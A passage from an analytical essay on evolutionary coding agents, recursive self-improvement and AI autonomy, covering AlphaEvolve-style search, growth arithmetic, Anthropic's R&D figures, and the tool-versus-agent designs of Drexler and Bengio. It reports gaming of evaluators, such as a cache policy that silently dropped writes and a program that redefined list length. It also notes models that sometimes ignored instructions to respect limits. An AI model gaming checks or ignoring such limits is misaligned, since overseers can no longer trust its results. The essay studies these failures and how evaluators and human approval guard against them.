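Scores alone also don't show what the search contributes. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve and used a language model to classify every edit, checking a sample against human judgement. The most common type of edit was tuning, such as replacing one number in a program with another. Edits that changed the structure of the algorithm were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the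 lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage.

The researchers also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and adjusted only the numbers in them, using a standard tuning method and 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the run's final result. A far simpler method could therefore produce much of what looked like discovery late in these runs.

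Besides adjusting settings, such systems do produce new structure, though less often than a rising score suggests. This study tested four systems for 100 rounds per run, and AlphaEvolve was not among them. Gupta and colleagues switched on the new mechanisms in one of their cache policies one at a time and found that two accounted for most of its gain. The policy behind the 5.3% figure kept none of the key parts of the human design it started from.

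### When the evaluator is wrong

A search raises a score that is only a stand-in for what people want. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects cases in which designs scored well without doing what the researchers intended. In one, Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for speed, hoping that they would learn to walk. Some grew tall and fell over, which moved them quickly enough to score well. In another, researchers wanted to repair a faulty sorting program and tested whether its output was in order. The search produced a program that passed by always returning an empty list, which counts as sorted.

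This problem persists with language models. In early experiments, Gupta and colleagues got a cache policy that seemed to beat the best human design by 3% to 4%. When a program changes data, the processor must eventually write the new version to main memory. The policy sent some of these writes past the cache, which the simulator did not support, so they were lost. Losing them freed cache space and reduced memory traffic, which made the simulated processor faster, but a real processor would have lost its user's data.

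The simulator had a check for this, but the researchers had compiled it for maximum speed, which removes such checks. Nothing else revealed the problem, because the simulator only replays recorded memory accesses and doesn't compute a result that could be wrong.

The mathematicians had similar problems. In the study by Bäuerle and colleagues, a mathematician found that a winning program had defined a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. Georgiev and colleagues used evaluators that were supposed to confirm that a function was positive everywhere but tested it only at selected points, so a search could find a function that passed the test without being positive everywhere.

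In a milder case from OpenAI's own tests, its models scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved an existing one. OpenAI suggests this may be partly because a new design could omit features, such as performance counters, that do little for speed on the test workloads.

A search can produce such results without any intention to cheat. The loop keeps whatever scores well, and an error in the evaluator can raise a score just as a better design can. Researchers still often describe these results in words normally used for a person's character. Gupta and colleagues write that ArchAgent was "willing" to take any shortcut, with quotation marks around the word, and the mathematicians talk about cheating.

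The effect grows with the amount of search. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one proposal in 10,000 happens to exploit a loophole that scores higher than any genuine improvement. If the proposals are independent, an engineer who tries 100 designs has about a 1% chance of finding the loophole. A search that tries 12,000 has about a 70% chance, and it will then keep that design and build on it. This difference comes from the number of designs tried and doesn't require any intent to cheat.

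A language model's proposals are less blind than random changes, because the model has learned from a great deal of code, probably including code that fools tests. Redefining the length of a list looks like a trick that a person would think of. But we can't tell from the winning score whether anything inside the model corresponded to a plan to fool the evaluator, because the loop would have kept the line either way. Random changes produced the same kind of result long before anyone used language models for this.

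Flawed evaluators still matter for safety, because a design can do harm without anyone intending it. The faulty cache policy scored better on the only measure the loop used. If engineers had trusted that score and built the policy into a chip, the damage would have been the same as if someone had sabotaged the chip. The danger increases as evaluators leave out more of what people care about, and it would be greater still if the algorithm were designing a plan of action for people to carry out.

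Instructing a language model to follow the rules does not reliably work. Gupta and colleagues told it to respect the storage limit "honestly" or face disqualification, but report that the models occasionally did not follow their instructions. In the follow-up, Gonzalez and colleagues had the evaluator reject any design that was too large. But each candidate program calculated the size that the evaluator checked, using code the language model had written, so the researchers also used other language models as judges and checked the final design by hand.

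Another common safeguard is a test set withheld from the search, which catches some failures. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from programming contests on the contests' private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning their public scores had improved in ways that did not carry over to the private tests. On one problem, a system lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests even though its public score had risen.

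Encryption code can give correct answers and still leak secrets. Gorantala and colleagues tested candidate programs on random inputs, required a standard level of security, and had a programmer review the best program before adding it to the library. A tool that proved the new code equivalent to the old could in principle reduce the need for that review, but they describe building one as an unsolved research problem.

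## Superintelligence: what generality lacks

Superintelligence requires a method to work on an extremely wide range of problems and do extremely well on each of them. These are separate properties, so AlphaEvolve may not be partway to superintelligence even though it has beaten specialists in several fields.

### Three definitions

Good (1965) described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom (2014) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Good's standard is slightly stricter because it covers all intellectual activities, while Bostrom's allows a few exceptions. Both definitions compare what a system can do with what people can do, regardless of how the system acquired its abilities.

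In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula that doesn't mention people. The intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction.

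This turns generality into a number, but the weights fall steeply as an environment's program gets longer. An environment with a 10-bit program counts about a million times as much as one with a 30-bit program, so going from zero to perfect performance in the second adds no more to the score than an improvement of one millionth in the first. A hospital would take far more than 30 bits to describe, so a system could become a better doctor than any human with almost no effect on its score. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no algorithm can find K(μ) for every μ. The scale also has no point that marks where superintelligence begins. Bostrom's definition is vague, but it is closer to what people worry about.

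Generality alone satisfies none of the three, since a method with universal scope can be useless in practice.

### Learning and competence

Drexler objects that Good and Bostrom define intelligence by competence, when the word often refers to the capacity to learn. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what she can already do. Learning ability and competence usually go together in humans, but one can exist without the other. If a drug stopped a brilliant engineer from forming new memories, she would still solve problems brilliantly.

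AI developers routinely separate competence from the capacity to learn, although the word "superintelligence" suggests a single thing with both. Each released version of a system can be fixed software that performs without learning. Developers can also collect experience from thousands of copies, train a new version on it, and distribute that version as a download. In the ArchAgent experiments, the search had something like a capacity to learn, and it produced a cache policy that was competent but could not learn.

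Drexler argues that engineers can freeze a competent system and test the frozen version for safety. If great competence required constant learning, a very capable system would keep changing, and no safety test would stay valid for long.

A language model with fixed parameters can still learn a new task from examples and feedback in its input, for as long as they remain there. Its behaviour can therefore change over a long session, even though freezing the parameters fixes how it responds to a given input.

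### Capability and dominance

Drexler also distinguishes "supercapabilities" from what Bostrom calls "superpowers". A supercapability is an ability that is enormous by present standards. A system has a superpower only if it is substantially better than the rest of civilisation combined at some strategically important task, such as hacking or developing technology, so at most one system can hold a given superpower at a time.

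A modern laptop would have given any government in 1940 an overwhelming advantage in breaking codes. It gives nobody that advantage now, because everyone has one and codes have improved. Similarly, two rival states with equally superhuman hacking systems would each have a supercapability but not a superpower.

Even a proof that some method leads to superintelligence would not show that the resulting system or its owner could dominate the world, because that also depends on how far behind everyone else is. Drexler accepts that the gap could become large, since a developer who uses AI to speed up AI research might pull well ahead of the nearest competitor.

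### The missing premises

An argument that a general-purpose method will produce superintelligence needs at least three more premises: that the method is efficient enough, that people can measure success in the domains that matter, and that the gains will continue.

Gradient descent on large networks differs from Levin's universal search in being more efficient. The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out such efficiency on the problems people have, and the evidence that current methods achieve it is strong and growing.

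Scoring is harder. A computer can check a proof or time a program in seconds, but nobody can try a foreign policy ten thousand times and keep the best version. Developers can have people or other models judge plans on paper, but this trains a system to produce plans that look good to the judges. Skills learned in domains with reliable scoring may also carry over to domains without it. How far they carry over is an empirical question, and the answer probably matters more here than any feature of the search algorithm.

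More computing power is one source of continued gains. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems). Ten times the compute therefore adds about 15 points (6.5 × ln 10). For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

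On this estimate, three 15-point steps would take a thousand times the compute, and six would take a million times. Training compute has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, but power, chips and money limit how long this growth can last. People who expect very rapid progress therefore tend to rely on feedback, in which AI improves the research that produces the next AI.

### The arithmetic of feedback

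Suppose AI research produces one unit of improvement, and that using the improved AI in research yields a further gain r times as large. That gain yields another, again r times as large, and so on. The total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + …

If each gain is half the previous one (r = 0.5), the gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and their total never exceeds 2. In general, the total approaches 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1 and grows without bound if r is 1 or more.

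| r | Total after 10 gains | Total after 50 gains | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | none |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | none |

Feedback is present in every row, so evidence that AI helps to build AI is not enough to determine whether progress will run away. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point and adds that neither half of the loop is automatic. An AI system can improve at general tasks without improving at whichever research activity is the bottleneck, and more research output may not produce better systems.

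The table also doesn't show how long each gain takes. With r = 1, if the first gain takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many gains would fit into two years. If each later one instead takes twice as long, the first four take 15 years.

And r need not stay constant. Suppose it starts at 1.2 and drops by 0.1 with each new gain, because the easiest improvements are made first. The gains grow at first (1, 1.2, 1.32), then shrink, and the total levels off at about 8.4 units. Someone who saw only the early gains might expect them to accelerate forever. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt" and think growth spurts are likely.

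### Why some expect an explosion

Good argues that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and he concludes that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

Good's premises do not fully support his conclusion. They show at most that the next machine will be better, not by how much. If the first machine designed one that was better by 1 unit, and each later improvement were half the one before, the total improvement would never exceed 2 units.

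The philosopher David Chalmers addresses this gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argues from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any human, and from there to superintelligence. The first step requires an "extendible" method, one that its users can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, because having more children doesn't make them more intelligent. General-purpose methods are relevant to his argument because a learning algorithm might be extendible.

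For the later steps, Chalmers adds a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 25th generation after the first is more than ten times as intelligent. In the arithmetic above, the thesis keeps r above 1. Chalmers treats it as a premise that could fail. The possible obstacles he lists include diminishing returns, systems that are not inclined to build successors, and people who prevent them from doing so.

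### Objections to the growth premise

David Thorstad disputes this premise in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that sustained growth of this kind is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have offered little evidence for it. Good ideas tend to become harder to find. Economists have estimated that maintaining the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also points to bottlenecks, physical limits on hardware, and cases such as computer chess, where exponentially more computing power brought only steady improvement.

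In the chip industry, each doubling has required more research than the last. The doublings continued for decades because the industry kept adding researchers, and in the scenario Thorstad criticises, the AI systems would be the added researchers. Progress will stop only if the amount of research needed grows faster than the supply of useful research labour. Thorstad's evidence makes that plausible, though it comes mostly from industries whose products could not do the research.

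In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is specialised to a situation, so a brilliant brain without the right environment accomplishes little. He says most of our ability to solve problems lies outside individual brains, in books, tools and institutions. He also argues that civilisation has long been improving itself recursively, yet science has progressed at a roughly steady rate even with exponentially growing resources.

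This is a good reason to doubt that a single machine could become superintelligent by rewriting its own code in isolation. It is a weaker reason to expect steady progress from the whole system of laboratories, chips and models. The world economy grew much faster after the Industrial Revolution than before it, so a feedback loop that involves a whole civilisation can change speed.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, examines a model from Bostrom's book. The growth of intelligence I equals optimisation power O, the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance R, the system's resistance to improvement:

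dI/dt = O / R

If the system works on improving itself, O increases with I. In the simplest case, O = I. If R stays at 1, intelligence grows at a rate of 10 when I is 10 and 100 when I is 100, so growth is exponential. But if improvements get harder to find as the system gets better, so that R = 1 + I/10, the rate is 5 when I is 10, about 9.1 when I is 100, and about 9.9 when I is 1,000. The rate never reaches 10, so growth becomes nearly linear, even though the system puts more effort into improving itself as it becomes more intelligent.

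To find out how R behaves, Benthall looks at prediction, which almost any other intellectual task draws on. He treats a predictor as a system that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on data. Such a system can calculate its updates more accurately only until they are exact, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently revise its prior, because by definition the prior is whatever it did not learn from data. To get better data, it has to interact with the outside world. Benthall concludes that a system gains little by rewriting its own algorithm and soon needs more hardware and data.

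That argument is convincing for a sealed system. However, a limit can be far above human performance, and Benthall doesn't estimate where these limits lie. AI companies also keep buying hardware and data, so for them R depends on prices and supply. Benthall says the argument is not decisive, and he suggests that regulators who control hardware and data storage may matter more than the people who design algorithms.

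### A loop made of research tools

In the usual picture of recursive improvement, a machine inspects and rewrites itself. Drexler thinks this picture has misled both those who fear an intelligence explosion and those who dismiss it. AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as designing chips, inventing training algorithms, searching for network architectures and building benchmarks. None of them requires a system that can do everything. If AI tools speed up each task, and this work produces better AI tools, the improvement is recursive even though no system has modified itself.

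He also argues that developers who could build a self-improving agent would already have systems that are good at AI development, which they could apply to ordinary research sooner and more easily. In his view, putting the whole process into one opaque agent would add difficulty without making it work any better.

Drexler's loop answers part of Chollet's objection because it runs through the kind of external tools and institutions that Chollet describes. It also separates two worries that people often treat as one, rapid progress and autonomous AI. Research could accelerate sharply without any autonomous system in the loop, so the lack of a self-improving agent is no reason to expect slow progress. Drexler sees no obvious limit to the pace, although he expected people to go on defining what the tools search for "for some time to come".

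For example, when Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in 2025, it said the system had made a matrix multiplication routine used in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Gemini models wrote AlphaEvolve's proposals, so if the company's figures are right, they helped speed up Gemini's training.

The figures also show how little one turn of such a loop can gain. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that saved 1% of total training time, the routine accounted for only about 5% of the total, and making it instantaneous would have saved no more than that. Any larger saving has to come from other parts of the process.

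### The benchmark record

Benchmarks provide the strongest evidence that general methods can reach very high levels of performance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI systems now reach the top of the scale within months on tests that the test designers expected to stay difficult for years.

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, is one of them. When it launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

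ARC-AGI-3 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. It puts a system into small interactive puzzles without explaining the rules, so it tests learning more directly than most benchmarks do. According to the foundation, humans can solve every puzzle. The best AI score was 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that included memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Both scores came from the same model on the same day, so some of the competence lies in the software around a model.

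These results make it hard to argue that current methods are limited to a few narrow skills. They are weaker evidence of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because benchmarks require tasks that somebody can score and so largely omit the domains where scoring is hardest.

They also reveal little about feedback. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, roughly in a straight line, while AI systems have taken on far more of the work of building AI. Their help may so far have only offset the rising difficulty. But the index's units are somewhat arbitrary, and a straight line on this scale could be a steep curve on another. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, because the evidence is inside the companies. One benchmark it cites, CORE-Bench, is fairly close to research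 work. A model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later.

### What Anthropic reports about itself

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's share of AI research, nearly all of them its own measurements. In September 2026 it introduced an index of how much of its research and development its Claude models do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Claude "leads" work at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

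By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90%. None of the work reached AL5, the level at which a system would identify a problem, then develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. Anthropic derived these figures from internal records such as Slack messages and says it used its own models to rate the work.

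Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the 26% figure the clearest sign yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the figure measures Claude's share of the work, not the speed of research. Claude may be leading many small tasks that nobody would have done before, or tasks that were never slowing the research. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress, which is compatible with rapid growth in Claude's share.

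Output figures have a similar weakness. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company also found human review of that code had become the bottleneck. In a hypothetical project where writing code takes 60% of the time and reviewing it takes 40%, writing eight times faster would cut the total to 47.5% of the original time, making the project about twice as fast. Even instant writing would make it only 2.5 times as fast unless review also sped up.

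Anthropic has also surveyed its staff, who estimated that they get roughly four times as much done with Claude. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, examined an Anthropic risk report that drew on a staff survey. METR warned that its own research shows how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions, and criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. So the survey may exaggerate Claude's present effect, but the lack of full automation is not a good reason to dismiss that effect.

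Anthropic does not claim to have reached full recursive self-improvement. According to The Decoder's summary, it describes three possible futures: progress stalls, efficiency keeps rising while people control the direction, or AI systems take over the whole process. The company thinks a stall is unlikely because the trends so far show no flattening, but a temporary growth spurt would also show none until its later stages.

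### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate something very close to r. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. To answer this, they multiply three quantities.

- The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency eventually improves for each 1% of extra research effort. Efficiency here means needing less compute to reach a given capability. They assume that both efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year, which makes this quantity 1.
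- The response of capabilities to efficiency is about 6.5 index points for each unit of the natural logarithm. They assume that better algorithms raise the index just as more compute does.
- The response of research to capabilities is how much research effort a gain of one index point adds. They found almost no direct evidence on it.

They therefore calculate how large the unknown quantity must be for the product to exceed 1. It must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by that much.

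As a rough check, they spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. That comes to 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Meeting the condition over the same period would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

The 9% corresponds to an r of about 0.6. A 1% improvement in algorithms would lead to a further improvement of about 0.6%, then about 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, r would be below 0.3.

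Other assumptions move the result in the opposite direction. One estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If nothing else changes, this lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and the same 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. They stress how uncertain the calculation is, and it clearly cannot rule out the acceleration. The calculation also gives an average over more than a year, while they believe the contribution per point has been rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months.

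The value of r might also fall as automation proceeds. Research needs experiments as well as ideas, and by one estimate about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A million automated researchers would still have to wait for the same chips. Some algorithmic improvements may also work only at a large scale, so they would help little until someone built bigger computers. But better AI also earns revenue that buys more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues leave this economic loop out of their estimate because they expect it to work more slowly.

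In a small study METR published in August 2025, experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration in effective compute (hardware and algorithms combined) by 2029 at 20%, while superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, put it at 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said there was a 60% chance of an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Such a system would not necessarily push r above 1, since it might build its successor no faster than people would have.

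Even an r above 1 might not lead to superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop requires only narrow capabilities. AI systems could rapidly improve at software and mathematics, where a computer can check the results, while progress stayed slow in fields where results are harder to check. A company could then have an extremely capable research system that still failed Bostrom's test of "virtually all domains". But the loop might also produce a more broadly useful discovery, such as an algorithm that learns a new field from very few examples, and the slow fields could then catch up quickly.

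## Autonomy: what it is and how systems come to have it

An AI research system could be extremely capable and still have to wait for a person to approve each experiment. Whether its developers would require this depends partly on how much they would lose from the delay. People often confuse whether a system needs approval with whether it has purposes of its own, because "autonomy" has at least three senses.

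- Permission is freedom to act without a person approving each step. This is what "autonomous" means in the claim under examination. People grant permission and can normally withdraw it.
- Self-sufficiency is the ability to finish a long task without help. Researchers can measure it in a laboratory, whatever the system's owners let it do elsewhere.
- Independent aims are aims that nobody assigned. A system with such aims would steer towards outcomes that neither its developers nor its users had asked for.

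Four systems show how far these can come apart.

| System | Permission | Self-sufficiency | Independent aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Full, within one house's heating | Almost none: it repeats one comparison | None |
| Chess engine | Depends on the setting: it displays a move or plays it | A whole game, but nothing else | None |
| Language model that only predicts text | None beyond producing text | Little: it can't look anything up or test its answer | Disputed |
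| Coding agent | Whatever its user allows | Hours' worth of human work on some software tasks | Disputed |

The chess engine runs the same search whether it shows its best move to a commentator or plays it against an opponent, and only the program around the search differs. The text predictor can write a moving plea for its own freedom because its training text contains many such pleas. Researchers disagree about whether training also gives it any aim that the plea expresses.

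The word "agent" has no sharp boundary. In a 2018 talk, Drexler said he was inclined to use it for systems that are best thought of as goal-directed, do some planning, and interact with the world. Self-driving cars fit this description, but a translation program doesn't, because it only turns one string of characters into another. A coding agent also fits, even if it has no aims of its own, because its user supplies the goal.

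### From text predictor to agent

The text predictor and the coding agent in the table can contain exactly the same neural network. Engineers turn the predictor into the agent by adding four things around the network.

1. Instructions. A passage of text at the start describes the job and gives a format for commands, such as one for opening a file.
2. Tools. An ordinary program reads the model's output. When it finds a command in the right format, it runs the command. The model itself still only produces text.
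3. Memory. The program adds each command and its result to the text that the model will receive next. On long jobs it may also keep notes in a file, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.
4. A loop. The program runs the model again on the longer text, and keeps going until the model outputs a command that means "finished" or the job reaches a limit on time or money.

The whole arrangement fits in a few lines:

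```
text = instructions + task
repeat up to 200 times:
    command = model(text)
    if command is "finished": stop
    if a person approves the command:
        result = run(command)
    else:
        result = "refused"
    text = text + command + result
```

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and its owner asks such a program to fix this. The model's first output is a command to search the code for the word "charge". The program runs the search and adds a list of files to the text. The model's next outputs are commands to open one of the files, change a line and run the shop's tests. One test fails, the program adds the error message to the text, and the model outputs a different change. Each output is a prediction of what text should come next, and none of the model's parameters have changed, but from outside the process looks like someone pursuing a goal and adapting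 to setbacks.

The line about approval determines whether the system needs permission to act. If the owner deletes it, the model becomes autonomous in the claim's sense, even though its abilities haven't changed. Using the learning algorithm doesn't require anyone to write the loop or delete that line.

Self-sufficiency is harder to add, because running a weak model in a loop mostly produces longer sequences of mistakes. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and one mistake ruins the job, an agent has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, it has the same chance of completing about 693. Companies therefore use reinforcement learning to train models on the kinds of tasks that agents will perform, rewarding them for completed work. Building an agent thus affects the model's training as well as the program around it, and a model trained this way is no longer a pure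 text predictor. But people still decide whether to build an agent, and they can run the resulting model without tools.

### Agency as an option

Özkural argues most bluntly that agency is optional. He says that most AI programs are not agents, and that even agents don't need full autonomy, since people can program them for whatever task they want. He describes a question-answering machine as passive, with no goal except to give the correct answer. He dismisses as science fiction the objection that a politician might ask such a machine how to win an election and get back a plan that ends humanity. That dismissal is too quick, because a passive machine can still produce a bad plan. Özkural is more convincing when he says that the simplest way to avoid the dangers of autonomy is to leave it out. He would still allow semi-autonomous systems for work such as space exploration.

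Karnofsky (2012) gives a more careful version in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and was explaining why it did not recommend the institute, a charity that worked on making superintelligence safe. He objected, among other things, that the institute neglected the difference between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. A tool then displays that action with a summary of the reasons and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out.

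Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can ask for another. He grants that one could fit a utility function to the program's behaviour, as to any other, but argues that no such function produces that behaviour, so nothing would lead the program to trick the driver.

He also answers the objection that a tool might need more data, and that collecting data is an action. He replies that the tool can treat its data as fixed and explain what further data people should collect. Some critics expect a system that improves itself to become an agent, but he thinks developers could run the improvement for a set number of rounds and get a better tool at the end. Others told him that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He replies that such a person would be ignoring ordinary caution,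 so the remedy would be security measures against reckless people.

Karnofsky's argument depends on being able to separate the calculation from the execution, which he wrote seemed intuitively right to him, though he was not highly confident. Language models support this only in part. Engineers can separate the text a model produces from the program that acts on it, as the approval line does, but they can't point to a place inside the network where it lists the options and scores them. They can therefore stop the model from acting, but they lack the transparent view of its reasoning that Karnofsky hoped for.

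### Drexler's design service

Drexler extends the argument from single tools to organisations of tools. He chooses engineering design as a hard case because a good design system would need to understand the world, make plans and talk to people, which are abilities that stories of dangerous AI usually include. He then divides the work into parts. For a town that wants a footbridge, the service would look like this.

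- A conversational layer talks with the town's officials, looks at their sketches and turns their wishes ("light, and easy for wheelchairs") into an informal concept.
- A specification layer turns the concept into formal requirements, such as a span, a load and a maximum slope, and revises them as the discussion goes on.
- A design core generates candidate bridges, simulates them and scores them against the requirements.
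- A shared library stores useful parts of earlier designs.
- Other AI systems, upstream, develop and upgrade these components.
- Downstream, people and AI tools screen the finished designs and compare them with rivals. Experience with the built bridges informs later work.

Drexler says that human engineers divide the work in much the same way, and that a single all-purpose agent would have to do all of it internally, because "hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away."

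No component in this service is assigned to improve itself or to bring about some state of the world. The design core, for instance, only has to find high-scoring bridges. Drexler adds that developers select components for efficiency, which tends to remove activity that uses resources without serving the task. This is a good reason not to expect the design core to plot against the town. Selection for efficiency gives less protection against harmful shortcuts, since a shortcut can save resources. The faulty cache policy in the ArchAgent experiments, for example, raised its score by losing data. Drexler warned earlier, in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), that engineers can build a risky system out of safe components.

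In his model, human oversight improves the design because the town wants a bridge that suits its people, and asking them helps to produce one. A trading firm, by contrast, gains nothing by asking a person about each trade.

Bostrom doubted that separate services could replace a general agent, because a modern economy contains too many tasks, and they change too quickly, for anyone to write special software for each. Drexler answers that developing new services can itself be a service. He applies this to curing cancer, which other writers had used as an example of a goal that might lead an all-powerful agent to steal resources or kidnap test subjects. Cancer research includes modelling, laboratory work, allocating money and clinical trials. Different systems could do these jobs, and the law already requires people to oversee many of them.

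### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to keep agency out of the most capable part of an AI system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) first proposed his "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts without pursuing outcomes. One proposed use is helping researchers build even smarter AI, which the paper describes as a particularly dangerous job to give to agents.

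Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, work out the theory. The central component, the Predictor, estimates

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

which is the probability that a statement y is true in a context x, given a fixed dataset D. They identify two ways in which current training may create unwanted agency, and they try to block both.

One route to autonomy is imitation, since a model that learns to reproduce human text may also learn to reproduce human drives. Scientist AI's dataset would therefore keep claims apart from facts. If somebody writes "nobody must ever switch me off", the dataset records that a particular person wrote it on a particular date. The Predictor has to explain why someone would write it, and gets no credit for writing similar things itself. The dataset records only measurements, proofs and similar items as facts.

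The other is reward for consequences. When developers reward answers that please human raters, they select for answers that influence people. The Predictor's training depends only on the fixed dataset and its prior beliefs, so it cannot reward the effects of the Predictor's answers. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* worried that a powerful question-answerer might issue self-fulfilling prophecies. If a widely trusted machine predicts that a bank will fail, for example, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction true. Training could reward such prophecies if it checked predictions against later events, but the Predictor's fixed dataset prevents this.

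A separate program, which people can read and audit, supplies any agency users need. Before acting, it gets the Predictor's estimate of the probability of harm, p. It blocks the action if the log-odds of harm from acting, ln(p/(1 − p)), exceed the log-odds of harm from doing nothing by more than a threshold α. For example, if doing nothing carries a 0.1% chance of harm and the action carries a 1% chance, the log-odds differ by about 2.3. A threshold of 2 would block the action, even though it raises the chance of harm by only 0.9 percentage points.

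Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To let a harmful plan through, the Predictor would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training does not reward that pattern. In a hypothetical example, if a plan could succeed only after 20 independent misjudgements, each with a 10% chance, the probability of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰.

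But a gap in the data could make those misjudgements happen together. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it measures safety against what the data imply rather than the truth. It doesn't cover misuse either. The paper also gives only requirements, not a finished algorithm, for the step that separates claims from facts. Scientist AI is a serious argument that a very capable system could lack agency, but it still needs a demonstration at scale.

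The Predictor's supporters also expect people to connect it to agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty before the patch is installed. The paper recommends additional checks that are partly independent.

### Why people might choose agents anyway

Even if tool AIs can be built, they may lose out to agent AIs. The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will win because they are worth more money and become more intelligent.

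The economic argument is that a slow human step limits the gain from a faster machine, as with the review of AI-written code at Anthropic, and that the pressure to remove that step grows as the machine improves. Suppose an AI system takes nine minutes to do a job and a human reviewer takes one, which is 10% of the total. If a new version works a hundred times faster, it takes 5.4 seconds, and the review is now 92% of the total.

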